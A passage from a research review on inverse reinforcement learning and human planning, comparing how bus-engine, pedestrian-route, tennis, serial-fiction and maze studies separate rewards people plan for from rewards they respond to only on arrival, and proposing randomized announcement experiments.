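| Rust's method | 3.62% | 0.71% | 0.40% |
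| ML-IRL | 3.62% | 0.64% | 0.43% |
| SAmQ | 4.92% | 1.55% | Ran out of memory |
| IQ-Learn | 114.13% | 112.98% | 119.18% |
| Behavioural cloning | 80.55% | 72.17% | 46.45% |

Behavioural cloning fits the choices but gets the reward badly wrong, as the theory of shaping would suggest. GLADIUS also worked despite irrelevant information. With 1,000 buses and 100 added variables that had no effect on costs or mileage, its error was 11.35 percent.

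Oddly, GLADIUS beats methods that start with more correct information. This is partly because the paper measures error by averaging over the decisions the manager actually faced. More than 99 percent of the recorded decisions to keep an engine came at a mileage of 5 or less, where GLADIUS is very accurate. At a mileage of 10, which never occurred in the tabulated data, the true reward for keeping an engine is −10. Rust's method is closer there, with an estimate of −10.12 compared with −9.36 for GLADIUS.

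This matters for forecasts because, as *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows, errors in an estimated policy become errors in the reward, and then in the value of a new policy. The error in that value is the discounted sum of the reward errors along the new policy's path. A forecast for a fleet that stays at low mileage would hardly be affected, but a subsidy for keeping old engines would lead the manager into states where the estimate is an extrapolation.

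A local reward would cause an error that more data cannot reduce. In the earlier example with two mileage levels, the manager plans to replace 5 percent of low-mileage engines and 50 percent of high-mileage ones. Suppose drivers complain whenever the manager considers keeping a worn engine. The complaints lower the reward for keeping it by log 3, and the manager never allows for them in advance. The manager then replaces 75 percent of high-mileage engines.

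| | True total reward | Reward recovered with the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a low-mileage engine | 5.02 | 5.38 |
| Keeping a high-mileage engine | 0.97 | 1.34 |

The anchor is correct here, since replacement is worth zero, and the recovered reward fits the choices perfectly. But both rewards for keeping an engine are about 0.36 too high. The anchor method assumes that the manager foresaw the complaints. Foreseeing them would have made high-mileage engines less valuable in the manager's planning and keeping any engine less attractive, so the method has to raise the rewards for keeping engines to explain why the manager keeps so many.

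This bias would not show up in the standard errors. Van der Laan and colleagues construct confidence intervals for rewards recovered in this way. The intervals remain valid in large samples even when flexible machine-learning methods estimate the policy. They account for sampling error but assume that the demonstrator plans with the whole reward. For this manager, the interval for keeping a high-mileage engine would narrow around 1.34 as the record grew and eventually exclude the true value of 0.97.

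## Field data on people and firms

Field researchers have to assume part of the reward before they can separate what people respond to now from what they expect later. Oyama's study of pedestrians is the most direct attempt to estimate both a global and a local reward for the same feature. In most other field studies, researchers assume full planning or estimate only how far ahead people look.

### Greenery and pedestrians in Yokohama

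Oyama used GPS traces of 410 walks in the Kannai area of Yokohama, which came from a supplement to a travel survey of the Tokyo region. The street network covers a square mile around Kannai station and has 724 junctions, 2,398 links and 8,434 possible turns between links. Oyama measured each street's greenery as the share of pixels in Google Street View images that a neural network labeled as vegetation.

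In the model, walkers plan their routes based on each street's length, sidewalk width and number of crosswalks. Greenery, multiplied by length, can enter the global reward, the local reward or both. The discount factor is 1. The table gives the estimated greenery coefficients, with standard errors in brackets. The last column gives the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures fit with a penalty for each extra coefficient, so lower is better.

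| Greenery | Planning scale | Global coefficient | Local coefficient | Log-likelihood | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global only | Fixed at 1 | 0.072 (0.057) | | −1701.2 | 3410.4 |
| Local only | Fixed at 1 | | 0.139 (0.046) | −1697.3 | 3402.6 |
| Both | Fixed at 1 | 0.019 (0.066) | 0.132 (0.054) | −1697.3 | 3404.6 |
| Local only | Estimated, 1.28 | | 0.096 (0.044) | −1689.6 | 3389.2 |
| Both | Estimated, 1.28 | 0.016 (0.062) | 0.090 (0.050) | −1689.5 | 3391.1 |

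When greenery enters both the global and the local reward, its local coefficient is 0.132 (t = 2.42) and its global one is 0.019 (t = 0.28). Oyama concludes that pedestrians react to greenery when they see it and don't plan their routes around it. The effect is modest. In the local model, ten percentage points more greenery on a street is worth about 4 metres of walking per 100 metres (95 percent interval 1.4 to 6.3). One extra crosswalk counts as much as 28 metres of walking.

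### How strong the evidence is

With the planning scale fixed at 1, a purely global effect fits poorly. Adding a local coefficient to the global-only model raises the log-likelihood by 3.9, a gain that would occur by chance in only about 1 sample in 200. Adding a global coefficient to the local-only model barely improves the fit.

Pedestrians may still take greenery into account when they plan, because the 95 percent interval for the global coefficient runs from about −0.11 to 0.15, which includes the local estimate of 0.132. If they planned for exactly half of the value of greenery, the two coefficients would be equal. The estimates differ by 0.113, with a standard error of about 0.10, so the data are compatible with this. We calculated that standard error using a correlation of about −0.5 between the estimates, which we inferred because fixing the global coefficient at zero lowers the standard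 error of the local one from 0.054 to 0.046.

The evidence for a local effect also weakens when Oyama estimates the planning scale. The local coefficient in the combined model falls to 0.090 (t = 1.79), which is not significant at the 5 percent level. Estimating the scale improves the fit about twice as much as moving greenery from the global to the local part does. Oyama does not report a global-only model with an estimated scale, which would be the fair comparison for the last two rows of the table.

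There is some doubt about the scale. A likelihood-ratio test strongly rejects a scale of 1 (the statistic is 15.46, and the threshold for significance is 3.84), but the difference from 1 is only just significant when judged by the standard error, which comes from refitting the model to 100 resampled datasets. The two methods usually agree more closely. A few unusual walks may account for much of the improvement in fit.

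Oyama also fitted the models to 80 percent of the walks and predicted the remaining 20 percent, over 20 different splits. The average log-likelihood per predicted walk was −3.981 for the global-only model, −3.973 for the local-only model and −3.965 for the local-only model with an estimated scale. The difference of 0.008 between the first two slightly favours the local-only model, which gave a typical predicted walk a probability about 0.8 percent higher.

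People who care little about what lies ahead would also respond weakly to distant trees, so Oyama's last check was for discounting. Oyama reports in the main text that discounting made the fit significantly worse, but in the appendix, discount factors between 0.96 and 0.99 fitted slightly better than 1, and the fit declined only below 0.96. The discount applies at every link, so a factor of 0.97 reduces the weight of something 20 links ahead to 54 percent. These results are evidence against the idea that walkers mostly ignore the future, but they do not rule out moderate discounting.

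### Other explanations for the Yokohama result

Greener streets may also be quieter, shadier or have more cafés, in which case the greenery coefficient measures the combined effect of these features. This makes it unclear what people respond to, but not whether they planned for it. Unmeasured features of the streets leading to the green ones are a bigger problem, because an unpleasant approach, like the street to A, can make greenery look local even when people planned for it. Comparing destinations would separate the two explanations without any assumptions about features, but 410 walks spread over 8,434 turns are too few for that comparison.

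Walkers may also plan with a rough idea of how green the area is, for example by expecting every street to have the average amount of greenery. Because greenery enters the model multiplied by length, this expectation slightly reduces the disutility of every metre walked, and the length coefficient absorbs most of the effect. Walkers are then surprised only by how much a street differs from the average. The estimated global greenery coefficient would be near zero even though these walkers do consider greenery when planning, as an average for the area and not street by street. Regular walkers and visitors probably differ in this, but the model does not include how well each person knew the area.

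Differences in taste can make a local effect appear where none exists. Suppose one street leads from the first junction to A and another to B. From A, one street has two rows of trees and the other has none, while the only street from B has one row. Half the walkers value each row at log 3, the other half value it at −log 3, and all of them plan with their whole reward. Both groups head for A with probability 10/13, because each finds its favourite street there. At A, nine in ten of the tree lovers take the street with trees and nine in ten of the others take the street without, so the walkers overall split evenly.

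An analyst who assumes that everyone has the same tastes sees no response to trees at A, so the global and local coefficients must sum to zero. The odds of 10 to 3 for heading towards A imply a global coefficient of log 3 or −log 3. The local coefficient is then equally large with the opposite sign, although nobody in the example has a local reward. Oyama's model also assumes shared tastes, since it has one set of coefficients for all 410 walks. The Yokohama estimates don't show the opposite signs of this extreme example, but milder differences in taste could still change how the estimates divide reward between global and local.

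The study also cannot distinguish people who overlook greenery in particular from people who underweight everything ahead. Naive present bias would give every feature a local part and raise the planning scale above 1. Oyama estimated a scale above 1 but put only greenery in the local reward, while noting that the model allows any feature in both the local and global rewards. Estimating local parts for distance and crosswalks too would test for naive present bias on the same walks.

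A global coefficient on something pleasant is also harder to estimate than a local one for a technical reason. If the planned reward for a street becomes positive, a walker could gain by circling the block forever, and the value function may not exist. Yao and Zhang, in *Perturbed utility Markovian choice model*, note that most earlier researchers avoided this by forcing coefficients to be negative, which biases the estimates when people like a feature. A local coefficient never enters the value function, so it can be positive without causing this problem. Oyama dealt with the problem by starting the search from a model that restricts how far routes can stray. The greenery estimates are small compared with the penalty for distance, so the problem was probably not serious in Yokohama.

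### Forecasts for greener streets

Oyama used the models to forecast how two plans for more street greenery would affect walks between one origin and one destination, with two parallel avenues between them. Both plans aim to draw pedestrians from the left avenue to the right one. The first raises the greenery index by 0.4 on a stretch of the right avenue. The second also adds greenery to the streets that branch off the left avenue towards the right one.

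The global model predicts that both plans would move pedestrians to the right avenue. The local models predict almost no change under the first plan, because people on the left avenue never see the new trees. Under the second plan, the local models predict that many people would turn, because they would see greenery at the junctions they already pass. Oyama therefore recommends greening streets that connect directly to the ones people already use.

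The choice between these forecasts depends on the global coefficient, which is very uncertain in these data. With a coefficient of 0.072, the global model predicts a shift under the first plan. The combined model's interval includes zero, 0.072 and values twice as large, so the first plan could have no effect or could work better than the global model predicts. Its effect could also change over time, because people who walk through the area every week would eventually learn where the new trees are, even if they overlooked them at first. Planting along the connecting streets is the safer choice because every version of the model predicts that it would work.

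These figures come from the July 2023 preprint. The study appeared in *Transportation Research Part A* in February 2024, with a title that describes the features as "visually" instead of "locally" perceived. Shibaura Institute of Technology's announcement gives the same conclusions about greenery and where to plant it. Nobody appears to have repeated the test in another city. Tran and colleagues, who searched the route-choice literature up to August 2026, describe the evidence on real interventions and on transfer between networks as limited.

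### Bus engines and mammograms

Economists have more often asked whether people plan at all, or how heavily they discount. In the classic study, Rust fitted his model to about ten years of monthly records on 104 buses, assuming that maintenance costs rise linearly with mileage. He compared a model of a manager with a monthly discount factor of 0.9999 with a model of a myopic manager, who ignores the future. The log-likelihoods were −6,055.3 and −6,061.6, a difference large enough to reject the myopic model.

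The myopic model came as close as it did by using a different reward. Its maintenance costs rise about 27 times as fast with mileage as the forward-looking model's, which gives a manager who ignores later costs a reason to replace an engine. The fits differ only because costs are assumed to rise in a straight line with mileage. If each mileage could have its own cost, the two models would fit equally well, as in the example with two mileage levels. The test also can't show which costs Harold Zurcher planned for, since he could have allowed for wear without anticipating each complaint from a driver.

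Exclusion restrictions let researchers estimate concern for the future without fixing the shape of the reward. Hanming Fang and Yang Wang applied them to women's decisions about having a mammogram. Their approach needs variables that affect what a woman can expect later, such as her future health, but not how costly or unpleasant the test is today. They reported evidence of present bias and of naivety about it. Naive present bias is a special case of a local reward, so their study is one of the few attempts to measure a local reward outside travel.

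But their proof of identification is the one Abbring and Daljord showed to be empty. Without a valid proof, another combination of discounting, bias and naivety might fit the same decisions just as well. The exclusion restriction is also questionable, because a woman's health may affect how hard it is for her to get to the appointment as well as what she expects later.

### Tennis serves

In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) treat the reward as known and infer the player's beliefs instead. The reward is 1 for winning the service game and 0 for losing it, since a professional presumably wants to win. The unknown beliefs are the server's estimates of how likely a serve is to land in and to win the point if it is aimed to the left, to the right or at the receiver's body.

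They fitted three models to ten pairings of leading male tennis players, with between 1,050 and 2,372 serves in each. The server maximises the chance of winning the whole game in one model, the current point in another, and the current serve in the third. By their count, the AIC favours the point model for four pairings, the serve model for three and the whole-game model for one. For the other two, a descriptive model with no planning did best. The AIC often differs very little between the point and serve models. When Rafael Nadal serves to Roger Federer, it is 7,207.3 for the point model, 7,208.6 for the serve model and 7,330.3 for the whole-game model.

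The serve and point models do not establish that tennis professionals look only a stroke or two ahead. As Anderson and colleagues explain, the serve model can account for the effects of foresight through the beliefs it assigns to players. Players serve more cautiously after a fault because a second one loses the point. A model with no foresight reproduces this by giving second serves a higher chance of landing in and a lower chance of winning the rally. The point model is also ambiguous. If winning the current point is always better than losing it, the strategy that wins the most points also wins the most games, so a player who thinks about the whole game may serve exactly like one who thinks only about the point.

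This equivalence may not hold if one serve affects the next. Anderson and colleagues allow for this "muscle memory", in which a player may serve better, or a receiver return better, when the ball goes to the same place as before. They conclude that players fall short mainly because they have mistaken beliefs about which serves work. If Nadal used the best strategy given the estimated probabilities, he would win 91.5 percent of his service games against Novak Djokovic instead of 71 percent, provided that Djokovic did not adapt.

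Other researchers dispute that the players are making mistakes. In *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) analyzed nearly half a million serves from more than 3,000 matches and found that men's win rates were very close to what game theory predicts for players who mix their serves optimally. Much of the disagreement comes from whether the analysis accounts for muscle memory. Anderson and colleagues reject equal chances of winning the point across serve directions for nine of the ten pairings when they include muscle memory, but for only two when they leave it out.

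The inference about beliefs also assumes that the server's only reward is winning. A server might also enjoy hitting an ace down the line, or feel uneasy about a particular serve while standing at the baseline. That would be a reward beyond the score, and possibly a local one. The model doesn't include such rewards, so it would treat the preference as a mistaken belief about the chance of winning.

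### Serial fiction

In their 2026 study of serial fiction, Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang anchor the reward by setting the payoff for leaving a story to zero. They include the chapter text in the state and adapt adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to allow for different kinds of readers. Lee's *Selected Abstracts* describes readers as trading off engagement, delay and payment.

Rawat and Rust report that, according to the model, the platform would keep more readers and earn more by charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving the weaker ones free. Free access helps readers who are willing to pay a lot get through the weaker episodes, and can increase what they buy later.

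The anchor separates present from future reward only if readers correctly anticipate how much they will want to continue. Suppose readers expect to stop after episode 7 with probability 1/2, but an unexpected cliffhanger reduces this to 1/4. If stopping has a payoff of zero, readers valued reaching that choice at log 2 before they read the episode. An analyst who assumes full planning instead calculates a value of log 4 from the observed choices. Without discounting, the analyst underestimates the reward for reading episode 7 by log 2, or 0.69. A platform that relied on this estimate might make the wrong episode free.

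According to *Modeling Story Expectations* (2024), an exciting chapter can keep people reading because they enjoy excitement now or because it leads them to expect more later, and the total effect combines the two. The paper uses a language model to write possible continuations of a story, then measures how positive and how exciting they are. The result is a measure of what readers might expect that is not inferred from their choices. It is still only an estimate from the language model, and a reader who never thinks about the next chapter would have no such expectations.

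### Route preferences in Google Maps

The Google Maps study has far more data than any of these. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) introduced receding horizon inverse planning. For the first few steps of a trip, the method allows for randomness in the driver's choices, as the soft Bellman equation does. Beyond that horizon, it assumes the driver takes the best route, which takes much less computation. The analyst sets the horizon to balance accuracy against computing time.

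This combination of short-range and long-range planning resembles Oyama's model, but it splits the shocks rather than the reward. With a one-step horizon, it corresponds to Oyama's traveller with a very large planning scale and no local reward. A scenic road has the same reward whether it is at the next junction or 50 kilometres away. A good fit with a short horizon may mean only that drivers pay little attention to the variability of their own later choices.

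The reward is also extremely flexible. Rawat and Rust put it at 360 million parameters, more than three for every trip in the data, so a model can lower the reward for one road to offset a pleasant surprise further along, as the equivalent planner does. This does no harm when the aim is to recommend routes on today's roads. The improvement in route quality is evidence that the method works for that purpose, but it doesn't show what drivers had in mind when they set out.

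### Forecasts checked against a real change

*Binge Consumption of Online Content* (2017) uses Coursera's switch from releasing course lectures one after another to releasing them all at once. The paper compares a model of myopic learners with a model of learners who have limited foresight. It simulates how release timing affects binge-watching and learning, then tests the predictions on data from after the switch. Learners who plan could respond to the new schedule before reaching the later lectures, whereas myopic learners would respond only when they reached them. This difference can appear only among learners who knew about the switch.

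Field experiments allow a similar check. Rawat and Rust cite the serial-fiction study and earlier work by Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin as cases in which a model fitted to a control group accurately predicted a treatment group's behavior. Such a prediction supports a model much more strongly than a good fit to past choices does, because many of the rewards that fit the control group would have predicted the treatment group's behavior incorrectly. An accurate prediction also counts against a local reward only for some treatments, since people with and without a local reward respond identically to some changes, such as an announced bonus on both streets out of A.

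## Experiments that control or measure what people know when they plan

Choice data record what people did, but not what they had in mind when they started. Experimenters can control this by deciding what people know before their first choice, or measure it by recording what they look at and remember.

### Obstacles in a maze

In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) had 161 people steer a dot through twelve mazes. Each maze was an 11-by-11 grid with fixed walls in the centre and seven obstacles. Participants could see the whole maze from the start. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle.

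Ho and colleagues' theory is that people plan with a simplified picture that contains only some of the obstacles. For a set of obstacles c, the person finds the best plan π_c as if the other obstacles did not exist, but then has to carry it out in the real maze, where those obstacles still block the way. The value of the picture is

value(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

where U(π_c) is the total reward from using the plan in the real maze and |c| is the number of obstacles in the picture. Every step costs 1, so an obstacle is worth including if leaving it out would cost more than one extra step. People choose among pictures by a logit rule, which gives each obstacle a probability of entering the plan.

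Awareness ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.13 for each standard deviation increase in the predicted probability. But people may also have noticed an obstacle because they had to steer around it. An obstacle's distance from the path taken explained the ratings better than the theory did. In a model that combined several explanations, dropping distance raised the AIC by 1,080, while dropping the theory's prediction raised it by 499.

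A second experiment, with 162 people, separated planning from moving. The obstacles became invisible when participants took their first step but still blocked the way, and half of the trials stopped after two steps so that participants could rate the obstacles immediately. These early ratings still rose by 0.11 per standard deviation, so participants had included the relevant obstacles in their plans. Distance from the best route also predicted the early ratings, so its effect in the first experiment did not come only from encountering obstacles along the way.

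Ratings depend on people's memory of their own thoughts, so Ho and colleagues gave 78 people a stricter test, in which they saw two obstacles and picked the one that had been in the maze. The odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 1.9 for each standard deviation increase in the theory's prediction. Control groups either looked at the same patterns without planning or followed a trail along someone else's path. After adjusting for what the control groups remembered, the theory's coefficient fell only from 0.65 to 0.58 for accuracy but from 0.10 to 0.04 for confidence, so accuracy is the better sign of which obstacles people planned with.

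These results concern planning and provide little evidence about how people respond on arrival. Even in the first experiment, where people could see the obstacles as they moved, Ho and colleagues excluded trials in which a person paused for more than two seconds after starting and so might have been changing the plan. The experiments also did not test whether people later anticipated an obstacle they had first noticed on the way.

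### When a feature is worth planning for

Unlike an obstacle, which changes where an action leads, trees change how pleasant the action is. The same trade-off could still apply to trees. If it did, the split between global and local reward would depend on the size of the reward.

In the two-junction network, a traveller who plans for trees worth log 3 gets an average value of 1.61 from the trip, and one who notices them only at A gets 1.56, so planning for the trees adds only 0.05. If the trees were worth twice as much, log 9, planning for them would add 0.23. If keeping the trees in mind reduced the value of the trip by 0.1, a traveller would leave them out of the plan in the first case and include them in the second.

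A city that plants many more trees could in this way turn a local reward into a global one. Oyama's model keeps the split between local and global rewards fixed, so its forecasts would underestimate how many people change their route early on.

In another version of Ho and colleagues' theory, the person can add obstacles to the picture for later parts of the maze, with a penalty of 1 for each addition. Unlike Oyama's traveller, this person takes the later additions into account from the start.

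### Making people look before they plan

Psychologists can record planning more directly by hiding the rewards. *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies* (2024) uses Mouselab-MDP, a game that Callaway and colleagues introduced in 2017. Players see a map of possible moves but must click on a stop to see the gain or loss there. Each click carries a fee, which gives players a reason to look only at what they intend to use.

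Players are most likely to look first at the end of a route if the largest gains and losses can lie only there. If large amounts can lie anywhere, they tend to start with the nearest stops.

A record of clicks can replace the assumption about which rewards are global. Let m(s,a) be 1 if the person looked at the reward of action a in state s before setting out, and 0 otherwise. Let r̄ be the average that the person expects of a hidden reward. If people use everything they have looked at, then

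g(s,a) = m(s,a) r(s,a) + [1 − m(s,a)] r̄

l(s,a) = [1 − m(s,a)] [r(s,a) − r̄]

The analyst now has one unknown reward for each action in each state instead of two. With measured features, a single coefficient for trees replaces b_G and b_L. The analyst still needs an anchor or a similar restriction. A record of clicks would also narrow the set of simplified pictures that the attention-aware method described earlier must consider.

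The standard game measures only the planned part, because a hidden reward appears after the player has moved to it and so can't affect that move. The experimenter could also measure a local response by showing the player, at each stop, the rewards at all neighbouring stops, as a walker at a junction sees the streets that lead out of it.

People could also learn to look for rewards that had surprised them. *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies* tracks people's clicks over time to examine whether they discover new ways of planning. An experimenter could use the same record of clicks to see whether a player who found a large reward by chance checks that stop first on the next trip.

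How much people look ahead depends partly on how much the experimenter charges per click. *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (2022) compares high and low click costs, each with a wide and a narrow range of rewards, to study how people adapt their planning to its costs and benefits. If people look less when clicks cost more, more of the reward will be local in games with high click costs. The split between local and global reward measured in a game therefore can't be assumed to hold on a city street, where looking ahead takes a different amount of effort.

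In another version of their maze, Ho and colleagues let 167 people reveal obstacles without a fee by moving the mouse over them, but only before they set off. The odds of looking at an obstacle doubled with each standard deviation increase in the theory's prediction. The theory also predicted the ratings of people who had seen the whole maze, so hiding the obstacles does not seem to have created the pattern. It may still have changed how attentive people were overall.

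### News that arrives on the way

Transport researchers have varied what travellers will learn during a trip. In *The Effect of Real-Time Information on Travelers’ Route Choice Behaviors* (Lu, Gao and colleagues), 128 students in groups of 16 chose a route home on 120 simulated days. At the first junction, they could take a safe road or a local street. The local street led to a second junction, where they chose between a highway and a detour. The highway had an incident on one day in four, and travel times on every road depended on how many people chose it.

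For four of the eight groups, a sign just before the second junction showed whether there was an incident. Nobody could read it from the first junction.

| Average per day in a group of 16 | No sign | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| People on the safe road | 6.98 | 4.21 |
| People on the detour | 2.05 | 2.27 |
| People on the highway | 7.02 | 9.52 |
| Changes of choice at the first junction | 4.95 | 3.84 |
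| Changes of choice at the second junction | 1.21 | 3.61 |
| Trip time, minutes | 60 | 42 |

The sign affected choices at both junctions. At the second junction, about 90 percent of choices followed the policy of taking the highway on clear days and the detour after an incident. At the first, the share of people who took the local street rose from 56 to 74 percent. Every group with a sign used the safe road less than every group without one. If the sign had no effect and the groups were assigned at random, this would happen with a probability of 1 in 70, but Lu and colleagues do not report random assignment.

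The prospect of news affected the travellers' first choice, which they made before the news came. They resemble the walker who knows that the market comes on half of all days. If they had responded only locally to incidents, their first choice would not have changed.

Learning from experience could also explain the result. Trips were much faster in the groups with a sign, so people who repeated what had worked would also have moved to the local street. Lu and colleagues simulated travellers who learn from the travel times they experience, and the simulation predicted the number of people on each route with a typical error of about one person. First-day choices could show whether people had planned for the sign, but with 64 people in each condition, even a difference of 17 percentage points would be about two standard errors. The experiment therefore shows that a benefit available only later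 came to affect the first choice, but not whether this took foresight or practice.

*Information impacts on route choice and learning behavior in a congested network* (Lu, Gao and Ben-Elia, 2011) had reported a similar result from a pilot with 12 people. Everyone completed 60 days without the sign and then 60 with it, so practice could explain the change. The paper calls travellers reactive if they ignore a sign until they reach it, and strategic if they allow for it beforehand.

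Some travellers seem to plan strategically and others don't. Gao and Fisher (2013), in *Adaptive Route Choice Modeling in Uncertain Traffic Networks with Real-Time Information*, report on a survey in which 74 people made more than 3,400 choices on maps. Some maps offered a detour and real-time information, and others offered only a choice involving risk. The simpler maps measured people's attitude to risk, which could otherwise be mistaken for foresight because the branch with the detour was also the one with the incidents. In a model with both types of traveller, the estimated share of strategic travellers was significantly above zero and below one. The choices were hypothetical, and the map showed people the detour before they chose.

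Such a mixture can mislead an analyst who assumes everyone plans alike. Suppose half of the travellers in the two-junction network plan for the trees and half notice them only at A. On average, they head for A with probability 73 percent. If the street to A has no reward of its own, the analyst will infer a global coefficient of 0.56 and a local one of 0.54, as if each person planned for half of the trees' value.

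In *Route vs. Segment*, Mak, Gisches and Rapoport (2014) had ten groups of 18 students travel through a network with eight routes for 50 rounds. Students in five of the groups committed to a whole route at the start. Those in the other five chose one road at a time and saw at every junction how many people had gone each way. Route use did not differ significantly between the two conditions, and in both it soon came close to the theoretical equilibrium.

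People in both conditions saw the traffic after each round, so they could plan later for congestion that had surprised them at first. But the equilibrium is the same in both conditions, and people can reach it by planning, by habit or by reacting at junctions, so the totals don't show how far ahead anyone looked. People who committed to a route at the start switched more between rounds, but their switches largely cancelled out.

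### Walking towards a goal by what is in view

*Global Route Selection using Local Visual Information* (Engstrom and Warren, 2024) studied people who had no map. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and walked towards a pole, passing through one of two doorways in each of three parallel walls. The doorways were in different places on each of 64 trips. The pole stayed visible above the walls for one group of 17 people and disappeared before the walk began for another 17.

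Both groups preferred doorways that were close, required little turning, and lay in the direction of the pole. Direction mattered less once the pole had disappeared. These preferences are responses to the immediate choice, guided by a rough idea of where the destination is. People visited each layout only once, so they could not learn what lay behind a particular doorway.

Walkers can still find efficient routes this way. A simulated walker that always chose the doorway closest to the direction of the pole found the lowest-energy route about as often as a model fitted to the participants' choices. An efficient route is therefore weak evidence that someone planned it. Oyama points out that many models of pedestrians reduce the global part to the direction of the destination. Such a model could fit these walkers well without showing whether they would use a map if they had one.

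### Announcing a distant feature to a random half

The most direct test is to tell a randomly chosen half of the participants about a distant feature before they set out, then compare the choices the two halves make before the feature comes into view. Random assignment ensures that the two halves have the same tastes and habits on average. All participants see the same feature when they reach it.

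In the two-junction network, suppose the trees on x are worth log 3 and the street to A has an unknown reward k. People who have heard about the trees and plan for them head for A with odds of 4 exp(k). For the others, the odds are exp(k) × [exp(b_G) + 1], where b_G is the value they plan for without an announcement. Dividing one by the other removes k:

ratio of odds = 4 / [exp(b_G) + 1]

A ratio of 2 means b_G is zero and the trees are normally local. The comparison doesn't need a twin junction, and an unpleasant approach to A cannot produce the same result. With about 175 people in each half, each making one trip, the experiment would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a ratio of 2.

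A ratio of 1 is harder to interpret, because people may have already planned for the trees, or they may have heard the announcement and ignored it. The experimenter can separate these explanations by also removing the trees for a random half of the participants and telling some of them that x has no trees. The table gives the probability of heading for A when k is zero.

| What people know or expect | Trees on x | No trees on x |
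|---|---|---|
| Told what is on x, and plan for it | 80% | 67% |
| Told what is on x, but ignore it | 67% | 67% |
| Not told, and expect no trees | 67% | 67% |
| Not told, and expect trees half of the time | 74% | 74% |
| Not told, but have learned from earlier trips | 80% | 67% |

The choices of people who receive the announcement show whether knowing about the trees changes earlier choices at all. Discounting would weaken this effect, so everyone else's response should be compared with theirs. On a first trip, people without the announcement can't respond to whether the trees are really there, but their overall probability shows whether they plan as if x had no trees or allow for trees on average. If they make the trip repeatedly, a growing difference between the two columns would show that they are learning to anticipate a feature they first met on arrival.

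Of the experiments above, Lu and colleagues' is closest to this design, but their sign offered future information instead of a fixed reward, and their results are averages over 120 days.

An announcement can also act as a recommendation. To guard against this, the experimenter could send everyone a message of the same length, but tell the comparison group about something that can't affect the route, such as trees beyond the destination. Some people won't read the message. If the message raises the share who know about the trees along the way from 10 to 85 percent, and the share who head for A by 10 percentage points, then knowing about them raises the probability of heading for A by 10/0.75, or about 13 points, among the people the message informed. This calculation assumes that the message affects choices only through what people know.

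Comparing people who say they knew about the trees with people who say they didn't is a poor substitute for controlling what people know. Tree lovers are more likely to notice trees, so the two groups may differ in taste as well as in knowledge. Mistaken reports also make the measured effect smaller. If 80 percent of those who report knowing and 20 percent of those who report not knowing really planned for the trees, the true difference of 13 percentage points would be measured as about 8.

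The test would be more informative on real streets, where people bring their ordinary knowledge and habits. A city could tell a random half of a walking app's users about newly planted trees, then compare the turns the two groups make before the trees are in sight. The trees have to be new, because people who already take a street's trees into account when they plan would not respond to hearing about them.

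If experimenters ask about awareness, they should ask only a random half of each group. Someone who has just rated seven obstacles may study the next maze more closely, and a walker who has answered questions about trees may start looking for them. If the people who answer questions choose different routes from those who don't, the questions have changed what people plan for.
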